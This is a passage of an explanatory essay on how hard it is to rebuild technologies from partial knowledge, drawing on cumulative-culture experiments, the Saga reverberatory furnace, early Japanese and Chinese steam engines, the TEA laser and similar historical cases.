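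This is about twice the true figure, because Simon's shortcut counts each of Hora's attempts as about five parts' worth of work, but most attempts succeed and take all ten. If *p* is the chance of an interruption, a watchmaker adds ((1 − *p*)^(−*n*) − 1)/*p* parts on average before completing an assembly of *n* parts. Tempus therefore adds about 2.3 million parts per watch and Hora about 1,170 across all his assemblies, a ratio of roughly 2,000. The lower ratio still supports the argument, and Simon did not take the number seriously when he applied the story to biological evolution.

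For someone rebuilding a technology, failed experiments are like the phone calls that interrupted the watchmakers. A bicycle is like Hora's watches because a builder can finish a wheel and leave it alone while working on the brakes. A batch of steel is more like one of Tempus's watches because a mistake at any stage can spoil it all. Simon thought clues also let people keep partial progress. *Chapter 8*, a set of University of Colorado course notes on his work, gives his example of a defective safe, where each click lets the safecracker leave one dial alone and move on to the next.

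### Is knowing that something is possible 90% of the way?

The commenter in the 2020 thread who argued from past conquests thought that some technologies are much easier to rediscover than to discover. For these, the commenter claimed, a person who knows the thing is possible is already 90% of the way there, and one who also remembers what it looked like and roughly how it worked is 99% of the way.

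An inventor who knows that a machine is possible can be sure that at least one of the 65,536 combinations works, although that knowledge doesn't rule any of them out. An inventor who instead starts out thinking there is an even chance of a solution should lower that chance to one in three after trying half the combinations without success, and to one in five after trying three-quarters. Most people would have given up by then, but somebody who has seen the machine working has reason to keep going.

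They can also skip projects that cannot work. If inventors spend as much effort on each of nine impossible machines as on the one that works, knowing which one works saves 90% of the effort. Nobody has measured what share of inventors' effort goes to impossible machines, and it surely differs between fields, but avoiding that effort is one way the commenter could be right.

Knowing the goal also gives people a reason to keep working. Maxime Derex (2022), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, argues that an entirely naive person's chance of making a bow by luck is "effectively 0", because the work is long and tiring and they have no reason to do it. Someone who knows what a bow does has a reason. Derex also notes that the ancient Greeks knew that rubbed amber attracts light objects, but electricity remained a curiosity until 1600 because people could do little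 with it before they had mastered many other effects. A time traveller would know that the amber effect was worth pursuing, but not how to draw the wire needed to make use of electricity.

Remembering how a thing looks and roughly works is like remembering some of its design choices. If a builder can test only the whole machine, remembering four of the eight choices leaves them with 99.6% fewer combinations to try, so 99% is not an outlandish figure. If they can test each choice separately, remembering four saves them only half the trials.

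But a builder also has to build the design after finding it. If finding the design is half of the total work, then eliminating 99% of the search saves just under 50% of the total. The commenter's estimate is most accurate when finding the idea is nearly all of the work. Another commenter mentioned a guide for time travellers that includes pasteurisation. A person who knows that heating milk makes it safer to drink, and roughly how hot and for how long, has little left to discover. The estimate fails badly for microwave ovens. Most people know what one looks like, and many know that it heats food with radio waves, but almost all of the work of building one remains.

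The simpler an object is, the easier it is to work out how to make it from a finished example. Zwirner and Thornton's *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* (2015) describes an experiment in which people improved the baskets they made over repeated attempts, including some who had no one to learn from. Zwirner and Thornton think early humans could have worked out how to copy a discarded tool from its shape and signs of use, but they find this increasingly implausible as an object's construction gives fewer clues to how or why it works.

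Even a simple machine can go wrong in the last 1%. One of the commenter's examples was the trebuchet that Cortés's men built during the siege of Tenochtitlan. They knew trebuchets were possible and presumably had a fair idea of how one works, but their first stone went straight up and came down on them. Damascus steel is a worse case. According to another commenter, the process relied on impurities in iron from particular mines. When those mines ran out, smiths who still knew the technique got poor results from purer metal and abandoned the process.

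### Improving a wheel without understanding it

Trial and error may not need much understanding if enough people take turns at it. This idea is part of the theory of cumulative culture, the build-up of improvements over generations to a level that no individual would reach alone. Derex and three colleagues tested the idea in 2019 with a wheel that rolled down a one-metre sloping track. Each of the wheel's four spokes had a weight that could slide to 12 positions, giving 12⁴ = 20,736 arrangements.

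Two things determined the wheel's speed. Moving any weight outwards made the wheel harder to set spinning, but moving the top and right-hand weights outwards also gave it a better start.

The participants were students in France, divided into 14 chains of five people. Each person had five trials and saw the speed after each one, then passed their last two arrangements and speeds to the next person. To measure understanding, the experimenters then showed the participants ten pairs of wheels and asked which wheel in each pair would be faster.

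On the last trial, wheels built by the first people in the chains averaged 123.6 metres an hour, taking about 29 seconds to roll down. Those built by the fifth people averaged 145.7 metres an hour and took about 25 seconds. The fastest possible wheel would have averaged about 154 metres an hour. Understanding did not improve, with an average score of 4.6 out of ten for the first people and 4.5 for the fifth.

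In 14 other chains, each person also wrote a short theory for the next person. Their wheels improved at about the same rate. Of the 56 people who inherited a theory, only six got one that covered both effects, and 18 got one that covered neither. People whose inherited theory covered one effect mostly tried wheels that fitted it. They came to understand that effect better and the other one worse. A half-remembered explanation might mislead a lone builder in the same way.

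Each chain had 25 trials to search 20,736 possible arrangements, when testing every position of each weight separately would have taken 48. Participants probably did so well because nearly every trial produced a speed they could compare with the last one, and because their guesses were informed. Most of their wheels were either balanced or weighted towards the upper right, so they had useful hunches even if they did poorly on the test.

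Nobody in the experiment had 25 trials alone, so it can't show that five people in a row do better than one person with the same number of trials. Derex accepts that one person could find the best wheel. His 2022 paper distinguishes this kind of improvement, which gets more out of effects people already use, from finding new effects. His example is a wooden spear that chimpanzees sharpen with their teeth. Better biting can improve the point only so far, and then they would need a stone edge, and later fire to harden the wood. He thinks finding new effects probably requires reasoning about causes, because many of them are useless until someone combines them with something else.

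The psychologists Osiurak and Reynaud argue that technology accumulates largely because humans can reason about how physical things work, an ability they call technical reasoning. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, Osiurak's account of their reply to the wheel experiment, describes a weakness in the experiment's test of understanding. Participants could answer "wheel 1", "wheel 2" or "no difference", and "no difference" was always wrong. People who expected all three answers to be right equally often would have chosen "no difference" about a third of the time.

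Osiurak and his colleagues in Lyon built their own wheel, wrote a longer test without that option, and added a control group who never used the wheel. In their study, published in 2021, understanding rose along with speed. In *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, a later experiment by Osiurak's group, participants received only partial or degraded information from the person before them, which is closer to the situation of someone working from memory. Performance and understanding still improved along the chains, and the solutions became more alike. People can apparently fill some gaps by reasoning about what would work, at least in a system this simple.

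A third team ran the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 people. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) report in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* that the written theories improved over the first four generations and that people with better theories made faster wheels. Scores on the ten-pair test were unrelated to the quality of the theories or the speed of the wheels. They call the original test flawed because participants practise building wheels but are tested on comparing them. However, the faster wheels may have led to the better theories, since someone who inherits a fast wheel can see that its weights are near the axle and write that down.

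In *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, Derex and Boyd say they claimed that a technology can improve without its users understanding it better, not that reasoning plays no role. They also object that laboratory objects are so simple that people can learn an unrealistic amount by looking at them. They doubt that anyone could work out alone how to build an Inuit kayak from driftwood and sealskin, and point out that the same person would also have to work out how to make warm clothes and harpoons, because a kayak is little use in the Arctic without them.

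This objection to the lone builder seems stronger than anything in the wheel data, because it concerns the time trial and error takes. A person might be able to work out each of ten things in a year and still freeze in the first winter. Habryka didn't face this problem during his weekend, because other people had already taken care of his food and heating.

### What bow makers know about bows

Real craftspeople are a better test than students with an unfamiliar wheel. The Hadza are hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania, and over 95% of the men own a bow. Boys start making their own as young as three. ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) describes how Jacob Harris and Brian Wood interviewed 64 skilled bow makers, aged 15 to 77, from five camps. They asked, for example, whether an arrow would fly faster, slower or at the same speed if the bow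 were harder to draw, or if the string sat further from the wood. Harris, Wood and Robert Boyd then compared the answers with findings from engineering and experiments.

The bow makers understood some of the trade-offs but not others. Older men did not know significantly more than younger ones, and no group of experts stood out. Some design choices seemed to follow custom more than performance. Yet these men make powerful bows that they use to feed their families, so a person doesn't need a full causal understanding to make a good bow.

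Causal understanding may still be useful to someone who has to start from nothing. The Hadza have a recipe that works and have practised it since childhood. A time traveller would have neither, but might know that a bow stores energy as it bends and be able to answer more of the interview questions. The interviews also tested what the men could predict when asked, so they may have missed tacit skill. A man who can't say what happens when the string sits further out may still feel that a bow is wrong when he draws it. Harris doesn't treat causal understanding and inherited custom as rival explanations, since the team also found aspects of the bows that the men probably did understand.

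### When the feedback takes years

A bow maker can test a bow by shooting an arrow. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses bitter manioc, a root crop that releases cyanide, as a case where people can't learn this way. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon spend days making it safe. They scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid into a drink, but leave the fibre and starch for two more days before baking them. The women spend about a quarter of their day on this work.

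Boiling alone makes manioc less bitter and prevents the vomiting and stomach trouble of acute poisoning, but it leaves enough cyanide to cause chronic poisoning, with swollen necks and nerve damage. Henrich imagines a mother who decides that the processing is meant to remove the bitter taste. She drops the steps that don't affect the taste, finds that the food still seems fine, and saves several hours a day. Years later her family falls ill, and she has little reason to blame the manioc.

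This hidden fault takes a very long time to appear. If each test took five years, testing six steps one after another would take thirty years. The search calculation counts this as only six trials and leaves out the time they take.

The mother in Henrich's story is imaginary, however, and the story doesn't show how people developed the process. Bitterness and vomiting would have quickly shown people that the root was poisonous, and could have led them to wash and soak it thoroughly, perhaps more than was needed to remove the bitterness. People who understood that much would have been reasoning about causes, even if they couldn't say what each step did.

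Slow feedback also makes it harder for a tradition to preserve useful steps. A group can keep such a step only if people who follow it do visibly better, or if nobody drops it to save time. British sailors, for example, had a working cure for scurvy in lemon juice, but the navy switched to limes, which contain much less vitamin C, and pumped the juice through copper pipes, which destroyed most of the rest. Ships had become so fast that few sailors were at sea long enough to fall ill, so nobody noticed that the juice no longer worked until an Arctic expedition came down with scurvy in 1875. Many people then concluded that citrus juice had never worked.

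A modern person has some ways around the delay. They know that a poison can build up slowly, which the mother in Henrich's example had no reason to suspect, and they could feed differently prepared manioc to several groups of animals at the same time. Researchers eventually solved scurvy by testing on animals. Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich fed guinea pigs on grain, and the animals quickly developed something very like the human disease. They were lucky to choose guinea pigs, which are among the few animals that need vitamin C in their food. The dogs they fed a similar diet stayed healthy.

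A newcomer to the Amazon who remembered that manioc contains cyanide would know not to trust the taste. But without a way to measure small amounts of cyanide, they couldn't tell which of the Tukanoan steps were safe to skip, so they would do best to copy all of them.

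## What happened when people rebuilt technology from partial knowledge?

Many builders have worked from a book, a picture or a memory, without someone whose every step they could copy. Their attempts are the closest thing to a test with whole machines, but hardly any of them relied on general knowledge alone. Most had instructions, an example or a trained colleague, so their task was easier than strict reconstruction. Their difficulties are therefore more informative than their successes, because if a team with a manual needs two years, one person without a manual will probably need longer.

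### A foundry from a Dutch book

In 1850 Japan consisted of semi-independent domains under a shogun, whose government let in almost no Westerners except a few Dutch traders at Nagasaki. The domain of Saga helped to guard Nagasaki harbour and wanted more cannon than it could cast in bronze, but its foundry workers could not melt enough iron at once for a large gun. They needed a reverberatory furnace, in which a tall chimney draws flames from a separate firebox over the metal, so that the iron melts without touching the fuel.

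Nobody in Japan had built a reverberatory furnace when Saga's engineers set out to make one. They worked from an 1826 book by Ulrich Huguenin, a Dutch general who ran a gun foundry at Liège. *Origin and development of iron and steel technology in Japan* (Iida, 1980) describes the book as a detailed account of the foundry's methods that also served as a metallurgy textbook. Sugitani Yōsuke, the chief engineer, had come across it as a student in 1847 and helped to translate it. The team also included mathematicians, metal casters and swordsmiths.

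Sugitani kept a record of the first 16 firings. *幕末佐賀藩の鋳鉄関連施設* (2010), a Saga City Board of Education handout for visitors to an excavation of the site, summarises that record. The months below follow the old Japanese calendar, which ran about a month behind the Western one.

| Firing | Month | Iron loaded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12th, 1850 | 900 kg | Half melted, but only about 30 kg ran out |
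| 2 | 2nd, 1851 | 1,200 kg | Half ran out and half stayed in the furnace |
| 5 | 4th, 1851 | 900 kg | Half ran out, enough for the first gun |
| 6 | 4th, 1851 | 1,080 kg | 60% ran out |
| 7 | 5th, 1851 | 1,800 kg | All of it melted, but it did not flow well |
| 14 | 5th, 1852 | 1,800 kg | It flowed as well as the team wanted |

The third and fourth firings also failed. Huguenin had warned that iron turns into something like thick syrup when the furnace is too cool, and Sugitani concluded that he was right. The team had read Huguenin's book before they lit the furnace, but it helped them only to recognise the fault, not to avoid it. An ironworker from Iwami, the province that supplied their iron, told them he had been through many similar failures.

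They also had to learn things about Saga that no Dutch author could have told them. The first moulding sand they tried was poor, and they did better with a sand that local potters used. The clay for the furnace bricks also came from the potters' hills. Each firing of a furnace took seven workers, about three tonnes of charcoal and 80 to 100 hours.

The tools caused as much trouble as the furnace. The team bored one early gun by hand because the water wheel wasn't ready, and the hole came out off-centre. With the wheel running, the first pass advanced about 30 centimetres in a day and a night. That gun took about forty days to bore, partly because the wheel kept breaking down. The dry season then lowered the water and stopped the work for months.

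By the seventh firing, the team had got the iron to run out of the furnace, but they couldn't see whether the metal was weak. Four of the early guns burst in tests, and the team found that the broken metal was uneven. The metal mostly improved a little from one gun to the next, but the gun they bored by hand was worse than the one before it and burst with only a small charge of powder. After the fourteenth firing, Sugitani wrote that the gun was not yet equal to a Western one but not far behind. In 1854, Saga's engineers got permission to question the Dutch at Nagasaki and took samples of their iron along. In 1857, they learned that two Saga guns had burst at a battery guarding Edo, now Tokyo. They suspected the composition of the Iwami iron, which they had been using from the start. In 1858, they told Dutch visitors that they made their guns thick as a precaution because their casting was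 still not good.

It took almost two years from laying the first brick to produce iron that flowed properly, and nearly five more to discover that some of the guns in service were unsafe. Saga City's *杉谷雍助と築地反射炉* (2005) nevertheless ranks this as the most successful furnace project in Japan at the time. The project reached level four, a build with the tools of an earlier age, but it is doubtful whether it reached level five. The guns were copies of a type from the 1820s that was already out of date. According to Saga City, enthusiasm for the furnaces faded once the shogunate let domains buy foreign weapons.

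### What the book left out

The domain of Satsuma, in the far south, built its furnaces after Saga, using the same book. Sengan-en, the site of the works, belongs to the family that ruled the domain, and its *Shimadzu Nariakira* (2021) describes two attempts. The firebricks in the first furnace melted and the structure leaned to one side. The builders propped it up with bamboo, but it then leaned the other way and collapsed. The second furnace worked, after local craftsmen supplied clay for stronger bricks and stonecutters laid a foundation with gaps to let out moisture. A visitor to Saga in 1855 reported that its furnaces had also tilted, so often that the builders had redone them about 21 times.

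A furnace at Hagi, in the domain of Chōshū, never produced usable iron. According to *Hagi Reverberatory Furnace*, a guide from Japan's transport and tourism ministry (MLIT), Chōshū sent four men to Saga in 1855 to learn the method. Saga refused to share it, but one of the men came home with rough sketches. Chōshū finished its furnace in 1856 and later gave up because of the cost.

Saga had the full manual and Hagi reportedly had only sketches, but Iida lists Hagi among the places that used Huguenin's book, so the comparison may not show how much the manual helped. If he is right, the Hagi builders had the book but lacked advice from somebody who had run a furnace. MLIT also blames their dependence on charcoal and pig iron, but this is unconvincing because Saga succeeded with both, according to Sugitani's record. When Saga tried coal in 1854, the results were poor.

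The builders at Nirayama, near Edo, got the kind of help that Hagi was refused. They sent a man to study Saga's furnace in 1853, and in 1857 Sugitani and a colleague came with a team of craftsmen. The builders finished their furnace that year.

In the early 1970s, the British sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a type of gas laser that a Canadian laboratory had recently announced. The physicists were well equipped and had access to published descriptions of the device, but none got a laser to work from written accounts alone. Those who succeeded had been in touch with someone who had built one. Advice from people who had only heard how it was done was not enough, and some physicists failed even after talking to a successful builder.

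Besides tacit knowledge in the usual sense, people trying to build the laser were missing a fact that nobody had noticed yet. The wires between one part of the circuit and the electrodes had to be short. Early builders didn't write this down because they didn't know it mattered. A visitor who copied the layout of a working laser got short wires without knowing why, but a person reconstructing a laser from memory would have no layout to copy.

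Saga's team succeeded with a book where Collins's physicists failed with journal articles, probably in part because Huguenin wrote to explain how a foundry runs, whereas physicists write articles mainly to report a result. The furnace also gave better feedback. Half-melted iron shows roughly how far a firing fell short, but a laser that produces no light could have any of a dozen faults, and fixing one makes no visible difference if others remain.

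A physicist in Britain could also give up on the article after a few months and visit a colleague, whereas Sugitani had nobody to visit and his lord kept paying. Collins's finding is strong evidence that written accounts were not enough with the effort those laboratories put in. It doesn't show that more effort would have failed too, since the Canadian inventors succeeded with nobody to ask.

### Steam engines from diagrams

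Satsuma also tried to build a steam engine from a translated Dutch textbook. Greatrex (1998), in *Comparative Perspectives upon the Introduction of Western Steamship Technology*, reports that the first attempt failed in 1851 and that a second engine drove a small launch in 1855. Sakamoto (1983), in *幕末期輸入船とその主機*, dates the working steamship to 1854. A Dutch officer who saw the launch in 1857 found that several faults limited the engine to two or three horsepower instead of the twelve it should have produced.

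A builder who had never seen a steam engine might have been delighted with that launch, because it moved and its movement didn't show that most of the power was missing. To detect the shortfall, someone has to know how much power the engine should produce, or measure how much coal it burns for the work it does. Sakamoto adds that the Japanese then suspended these efforts and imported ships. Newer kinds of engine were too hard to make without machine tools and supporting industries, and foreign pressure left no time to develop them.

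Tanaka Hisashige, a maker of clocks and mechanical toys, was the engineer who came closest to working from general knowledge. In 1852 he built two model steamers with brass engines and tried them on his garden pond. In 1853 he wrote that he had no explanation of how Western engines were built and had thought his long experience would be enough. He now wanted books, and was sure that with them he could make better machines than Western craftsmen. In 1865, 13 years after the models, he helped lead the work on a full-size, ten-horsepower paddle steamer that Saga completed. By then he had colleagues, a laboratory and a shipyard, and Saga had employed a Dutch engineer.

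Tanaka was hardly an ordinary educated person, and he had begun to study the principles of steam power before he built the models. Allowing for that, his work is the best evidence here for the optimists, because one very good mechanic with an outline of the idea produced a working model in a short time. The gap between a model that ran on a pond and a ship that could go to sea is equally good evidence for the other side.

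In China, Zheng Fuguang began research on steam engines in 1841. He couldn't make sense of the drawings he had, and a model ship about six feet long didn't help because the machinery was hidden inside the hull. He understood the engine only when he saw a diagram of the interior and could match it to the drawings. His experience counts against the 2020 thread's estimate that remembering what a machine looked like and roughly how it worked gets you 99% of the way.

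Two other Chinese engineers, Xu Shou and Hua Hengfang, got further. Their main source was a short encyclopaedia of Western science with twelve sections on the steam engine. A senior official invited them and four other men to Anqing in December 1861, and they showed him a working engine the following July. Their first steamboat stopped after a few hundred metres in November 1863 because its engine was too weak. By January 1864 they had a boat that reached about 7 km/h, and in 1865 they completed a 25-ton steamer that reached about 11 km/h. They had no Western engineers, although the larger ship's boiler, axles and funnel came from outside their yard.

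Greatrex argues that Japan built a steamship industry, while China largely did not, because Japan had informal networks of scholars and engineers, used traditional craftsmen, kept records in Japanese, and was willing to start small. But Xu and Hua took about two years to build a usable launch, no longer than Satsuma took. They may have had an easier time, since Western steamers were a familiar sight on the Chinese coast by the 1860s. Even so, the countries seem to have differed less in whether a few gifted people could build a first engine than in what happened to them afterwards. In the 1840s, for example, Chinese officials had lost interest once peace came.

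The history of the ironworks at Kamaishi, in northern Japan, supports the advice to start small. Ōshima Takatō, who had also translated Huguenin, built a small blast furnace there that first ran in the winter of 1857–58. A blast furnace makes iron from ore, whereas a reverberatory furnace only melts existing iron. By 1868 the district had about ten blast furnaces, which made some 3,000 tons of iron a year. Ōshima wanted the new national government to build five modest furnaces and use horse-drawn carts, but it overruled him and bought two large British furnaces and a railway. The works opened in 1880 under a British engineer and closed in 1882, after coke that did not suit the ore blocked the outlet for the molten iron.

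The merchant family that took over the site had almost no experience with iron. They began with a furnace that made five or six tons a day, like Ōshima's, and restarted the large furnaces in 1894 with a professor's help. Iida uses this history to argue that local knowledge mattered more than imported expertise. He is perhaps too generous to Ōshima, because nobody tried Ōshima's plan for the larger works. Iida also mentions failures with small-scale local methods, including a blast furnace begun in Hokkaido in 1855 to smelt iron sand.

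### An example to copy, or an expert to ask

Three centuries earlier, Japanese smiths had copied foreign guns by working from examples instead of a book. In 1543 Portuguese traders reached the island of Tanegashima on a Chinese ship, and its lord bought two matchlock firearms and told a swordsmith to copy them. According to a chronicle written for the ruling family in 1606, the swordsmith could reproduce the shape but not the screw mechanism that closed the rear end of the barrel. He learned how to make it the next year from a smith who arrived on another foreign ship, and production then increased rapidly. The Portuguese traveller Fernão Mendes Pinto, a notorious exaggerator, put the number of guns in Japan at more than 300,000 by the 1550s, but the guns did spread quickly.

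The smith was a master metalworker with a perfect specimen to copy, but one detail still stopped him for about a year. MLIT's *Dutch Naval Cannon* notes that Japanese gunsmiths soon made excellent matchlocks but had trouble making heavy cannon barrels as durable as European ones.

Japanese craftsmen had trouble with screws again in the 1850s. After an American fleet arrived in 1853, several domains built Western-style ships that leaked. *Introducing a French Technological System* cites the official history of the Yokosuka Dockyard, which attributes the leaks partly to missing tools and parts. Shipwrights who could not make screw nails, nuts and bolts used ordinary nails, and the timbers worked loose in rough seas. The dockyard was built with French help, so its historians had some reason to play down earlier Japanese efforts, but the explanation is plausible. Gunsmiths had been making screws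 by hand for three hundred years by then, but a ship needs far more of them than a gun does.

The builders of the ships that a commenter in the 2020 thread offered as evidence for the lone traveller faced far fewer obstacles. Martín López, a Spaniard who knew shipbuilding, directed the building of thirteen small warships for Hernán Cortés between the autumn of 1520 and April 1521. Large numbers of Tlaxcalan allies cut the timber, helped with the building and carried the pieces overland to the lake around Tenochtitlan. Iron fittings, rigging and sails came from the ships that had brought the Spaniards from Cuba. López had also built four ships on the same lake a year earlier, but the Mexica burned them.

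His fleet worked, so it belongs at level five. But López had the training, a willing workforce and the parts that were hardest to make, and a person from 2020 who arrived alone in 1200 would start with none of these. The case shows how much one expert can add to a society that already has skilled carpenters. That is an important part of the commenter's argument about conquest, but it provides little evidence about what someone could build from general knowledge.

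### Parts that somebody else made

Prisoners of war in the 1940s built radios in their camps. At Sandakan, a Japanese camp in Borneo, Australian prisoners had a receiver working within months of arriving in 1942. The builders included signals officers, who knew radio well. They improvised some components, and people outside smuggled in others. Soldiers elsewhere used a coil of wire, a razor blade and a pencil lead to make simpler sets that could receive a strong station without a power supply.

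Even those simple sets normally needed a factory-made earphone. The prisoners also had an advantage over a traveller to 1200, because powerful transmitters were already on the air. In 1200 even a good radio receiver would be silent, so its builder could not tell it from a bad one.

William Kamkwamba had the least training of any builder here. In 2002, when he was 14, his family in Malawi could not pay his school fees, and he began using a village library. There he found an American textbook, *Using Energy*, which had a picture of windmills and explained that they could generate electricity, but gave no plans for building one. He first tried a miniature version. For the full-size windmill, he made blades from plastic pipe that he heated and flattened, and mounted them on a tractor fan. A bicycle frame and chain carried the motion to a bicycle dynamo, the small generator that powers a headlamp.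 A cousin and a friend helped him, and he paid a welder. After some months of gathering parts, he had a windmill that produced about 12 watts, enough for a few small bulbs.

This is close to what Habryka had in mind, a clever person with scattered facts, some time and a lot of feedback. Kamkwamba also had practice from repairing radios with his cousin. His windmill reached level five in his own village, where most houses had no electricity. But he built it from parts of other machines, which is much easier than starting from raw materials. The dynamo contained magnets and fine insulated wire that he could not have made and didn't need to know how to make.

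### Two attempts by arrangement

Most of these people had a practical aim, such as winning a war or lighting a house, but the BBC series *Rough Science*, which began in 2000, set tasks as deliberate challenges. It gave a handful of scientists in a remote place about three days to make things like a radio or an insect repellent from local materials and a limited set of tools. They often made something that worked, at least long enough to demonstrate it.

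The five scientists in the series had training well above general knowledge, in several subjects. The producers also had to choose tasks that would make good television, which ruled out any that were likely to fail. The series is decent evidence that a few versatile scientists can produce a crude demonstration from scrap in a few days if someone has picked a task of the right size.

The Nth Country Experiment, run at the Livermore laboratory in California in the 1960s, had a much more careful design. The laboratory wanted to know whether a country without specialists could design a nuclear weapon. It gave the problem to physicists with recent doctorates and no weapons experience, and allowed them only public sources. When they wanted an experimental result, they described the experiment in writing, and specialists told them what would have happened. Specialists also judged the final design.

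This arrangement avoids much of what went wrong with the bicycle bet. The organisers fixed in advance what the participants could read, and people who knew the answer decided whether the design was good enough. But it tests only level two, a design that would work. Because the experiment is on paper, it leaves out practical problems such as melting bricks. The participants also received clean results from experts, whereas Sugitani's team had to work out whether a bad gun was due to the iron, the furnace or a crooked hole.

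### Can people forget how?

In 1995, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons technology depends on skills that pass from person to person, and could disappear if people stopped practising them, even if every document survived. The designers they interviewed described judgement that newcomers took years to acquire from older colleagues. If a whole generation passed without that practice, MacKenzie and Spinardi reasoned, later designers would have to reinvent part of what their predecessors knew. They did not claim that this would be as hard as the original invention. The later designers would know that such weapons were possible, and would probably have better computers.

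The argument follows if the tacit part is large. Collins's work on lasers suggests that it is, but the Saga furnace is partial evidence against this. Saga's builders recovered a working process from a book without meeting anyone who had used it, though they lost a year and a half to faults that an experienced Dutch founder might have spotted on the first day. For technology of that kind, "lost" may mean "recoverable with a lot of time and effort". Recovery also depends on related skills surviving. Saga still had bronze casters and potters who understood heat-resistant clay, and the book alone probably could not have replaced their skills.

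Damascus steel, if it did disappear because the ore changed, is a warning against blaming every loss on tacit knowledge.

### Which attempts people remember

Anyone who collects stories of this kind will find mostly successes. Kamkwamba became known because journalists heard about his working windmill. If another teenager built one that never lit a bulb, the attempt probably went unreported.

Gaps in the historical record can make success look much more common than it was. Suppose 100 people try to rebuild something and 10 succeed, but historians hear of nine in ten successes and only one in twenty failures. They will know of nine successes and four or five failures, so the success rate will appear to be about two in three when it is really one in ten. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, which makes it hard to use such cases to estimate anyone's chances.

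The Japanese furnaces are the least distorted group of cases, because they were government projects that left written records and ruins. Iida names five places that used Huguenin's book for their furnaces: Saga, Satsuma's capital Kagoshima, Hagi, Nirayama and Mito. Four of them eventually cast guns, although Mito's first mortars failed because the iron was poor. That rate is high, but the attempts were not independent. Nirayama had engineers from Saga, and Mito had men from three other domains, including Satsuma. These cases are also weak evidence about individuals, because a ruler funded every project.

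The record is also biased in the other direction, toward understating what people could rebuild. People rarely spend years rebuilding something they can buy, as Saga's loss of interest in its furnaces shows, so there are few recorded attempts by people who might well have succeeded. Those who did try were often at war or very poor, and they stopped when the result was good enough for their purpose. For example, a prisoner with a working receiver had no reason to find out whether he could also have made the earphone.

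The table includes only the failures that somebody recorded, so the true numbers may be higher.

| Case | What the builders knew | Tools and helpers | Time and known failures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saga furnace, 1850–52 | A full Dutch manual | Casters, swordsmiths, potters' materials, a lord's funding | Nearly two years; four failed firings, then nine imperfect ones | Usable iron guns, some with hidden faults |
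| Satsuma furnace, 1850s | The same manual | Local craftsmen and stonecutters | One collapsed furnace | Cast cannon |
| Hagi furnace, 1855–56 | Rough sketches, perhaps the manual | A domain's funding, no help from Saga | About a year to build | No usable iron |
| Satsuma steam engine, 1851–55 | A translated textbook with diagrams | A domain's workshops | About four years; one failed engine | Two or three horsepower instead of twelve |
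| Anqing steam launch, 1861–64 | A short encyclopaedia | A small team with official support | About two years; one launch that stopped | A slow but working launch |
| TEA laser, early 1970s | Published articles only | Well-equipped physics laboratories | Every attempt from written accounts alone | No working laser until builders had contact with a successful one |
| Tanegashima firearms, 1543–44 | Two finished examples | A swordsmith, later a foreign smith | About a year; one detail he could not copy | Good guns in large numbers |
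| López's ships, 1520–21 | A trained shipbuilder's knowledge | Many Tlaxcalan workers, salvaged fittings | About seven months | A fleet that fought on the lake |
| Sandakan radio, 1942 | Signals training | Scrap and smuggled parts | A few months | A working receiver |
| Kamkwamba's windmill, 2002 | A textbook picture and basic physics | Scrap parts, two helpers, a welder | Some months | About 12 watts |
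| *Rough Science*, from 2000 | Scientific training in several fields | Limited tools, tasks chosen by producers | About three days per task | Crude devices, often working |

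## How much of a technology lies in tools, materials and other people?

Saga's engineers had a manual, but they also depended on potters, bronze casters and iron smelters who had long known their trades. In her 2020 post, Grace imagined a much larger group, the whole society of 2020, moved to the year 1200 with its metalworkers, electricians and factory builders but without its equipment. Together, these people would know everything needed to run a modern economy. Could they return directly to the technology of 2020?

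Grace saw a way this could fail. People in 1200 know how to make the goods of 1200 with the tools of 1200. Over twenty years they work out how to use those tools to make slightly better ones, the tools of 1220. They leave their children the new tools and the knowledge of how to use them. The children don't need the old tools, so they may never learn to make or use them. After 41 of these steps, people in 2020 have excellent tools and can make more of them, as long as they start with the tools of 2020. They may have no record of the earlier generations of tools that led to theirs.

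Grace offered this as a possibility and asked whether it was truer than her first impression, that many people's small innovations simply add up. One commenter gave an example from software. A compiler is a program that turns the code people write into instructions a computer can run. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so they need an older working copy to build the new one. Someone could have all of a compiler's code and still be unable to build it without that older copy.

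The weakest part of Grace's argument is the idea that a society forgets a method when it stops relying on it. Another commenter pointed out that in 2020 there were also historians and archaeologists who knew about old tools, and that people still know how to smelt bronze. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 41 steps has a 95% chance of being known to somebody alive. The chance that all 41 are known is then 0.95⁴¹, or about 12%, so Grace would probably be right that the record has gaps. But there would be only about two gaps on average, and people who know the steps before and after a gap have an easier problem than the original inventors had.

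The same commenter thought that a shortage of ideas and buyers had delayed each generation of tools at least as much as the difficulty of making them, so people who already knew what to build could shorten a twenty-year step to one year. This is plausible for many steps, but the slow ones would take up most of the time. If 30 of the 41 steps took one year each and the other 11 still took twenty, the whole sequence would take 250 years.

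The reply that best supports Grace's conclusion is about poverty. People who moved to 1200 without their belongings would be massively poorer, and many of the experts would have to work in farming and construction. Another commenter described how this would slow industry. The Bessemer converter, a large vessel for making cheap steel, contains tons of steel, which its builders would first have to make by expensive older methods. They would also need machines to shape its parts, and more steel to build those machines. Farming would leave little surplus to support any of this work. The commenter's guess, admittedly a very uninformed one, was that a medieval society would need three to ten generations to reach modern technology, even if everyone had a modern education, trade routes stayed open and there were no wars. The reasoning holds even if nobody has forgotten anything.

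### From ore to a ball bearing

A tool chain is the sequence of tools and materials needed to make the tools and materials for a final product. The steel balls in a bicycle's bearings are a good example because they look simple. A bicycle has well over a hundred, in the wheels, pedals, cranks and steering. Together they weigh less than 100 grams, so a medieval smith could easily find enough metal.

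| Step | What the maker does | What the maker needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | Heats ore with charcoal in a clay furnace, then hammers the waste out of the spongy lump | Ore, charcoal, bellows, suitable clay | Leftover waste starts cracks |
| Steel | Bakes thin bars in charcoal for days to add about 1% carbon, then melts them in a sealed pot to spread it evenly | A pot and furnace that survive about 1,500 °C | Uneven carbon leaves soft spots |
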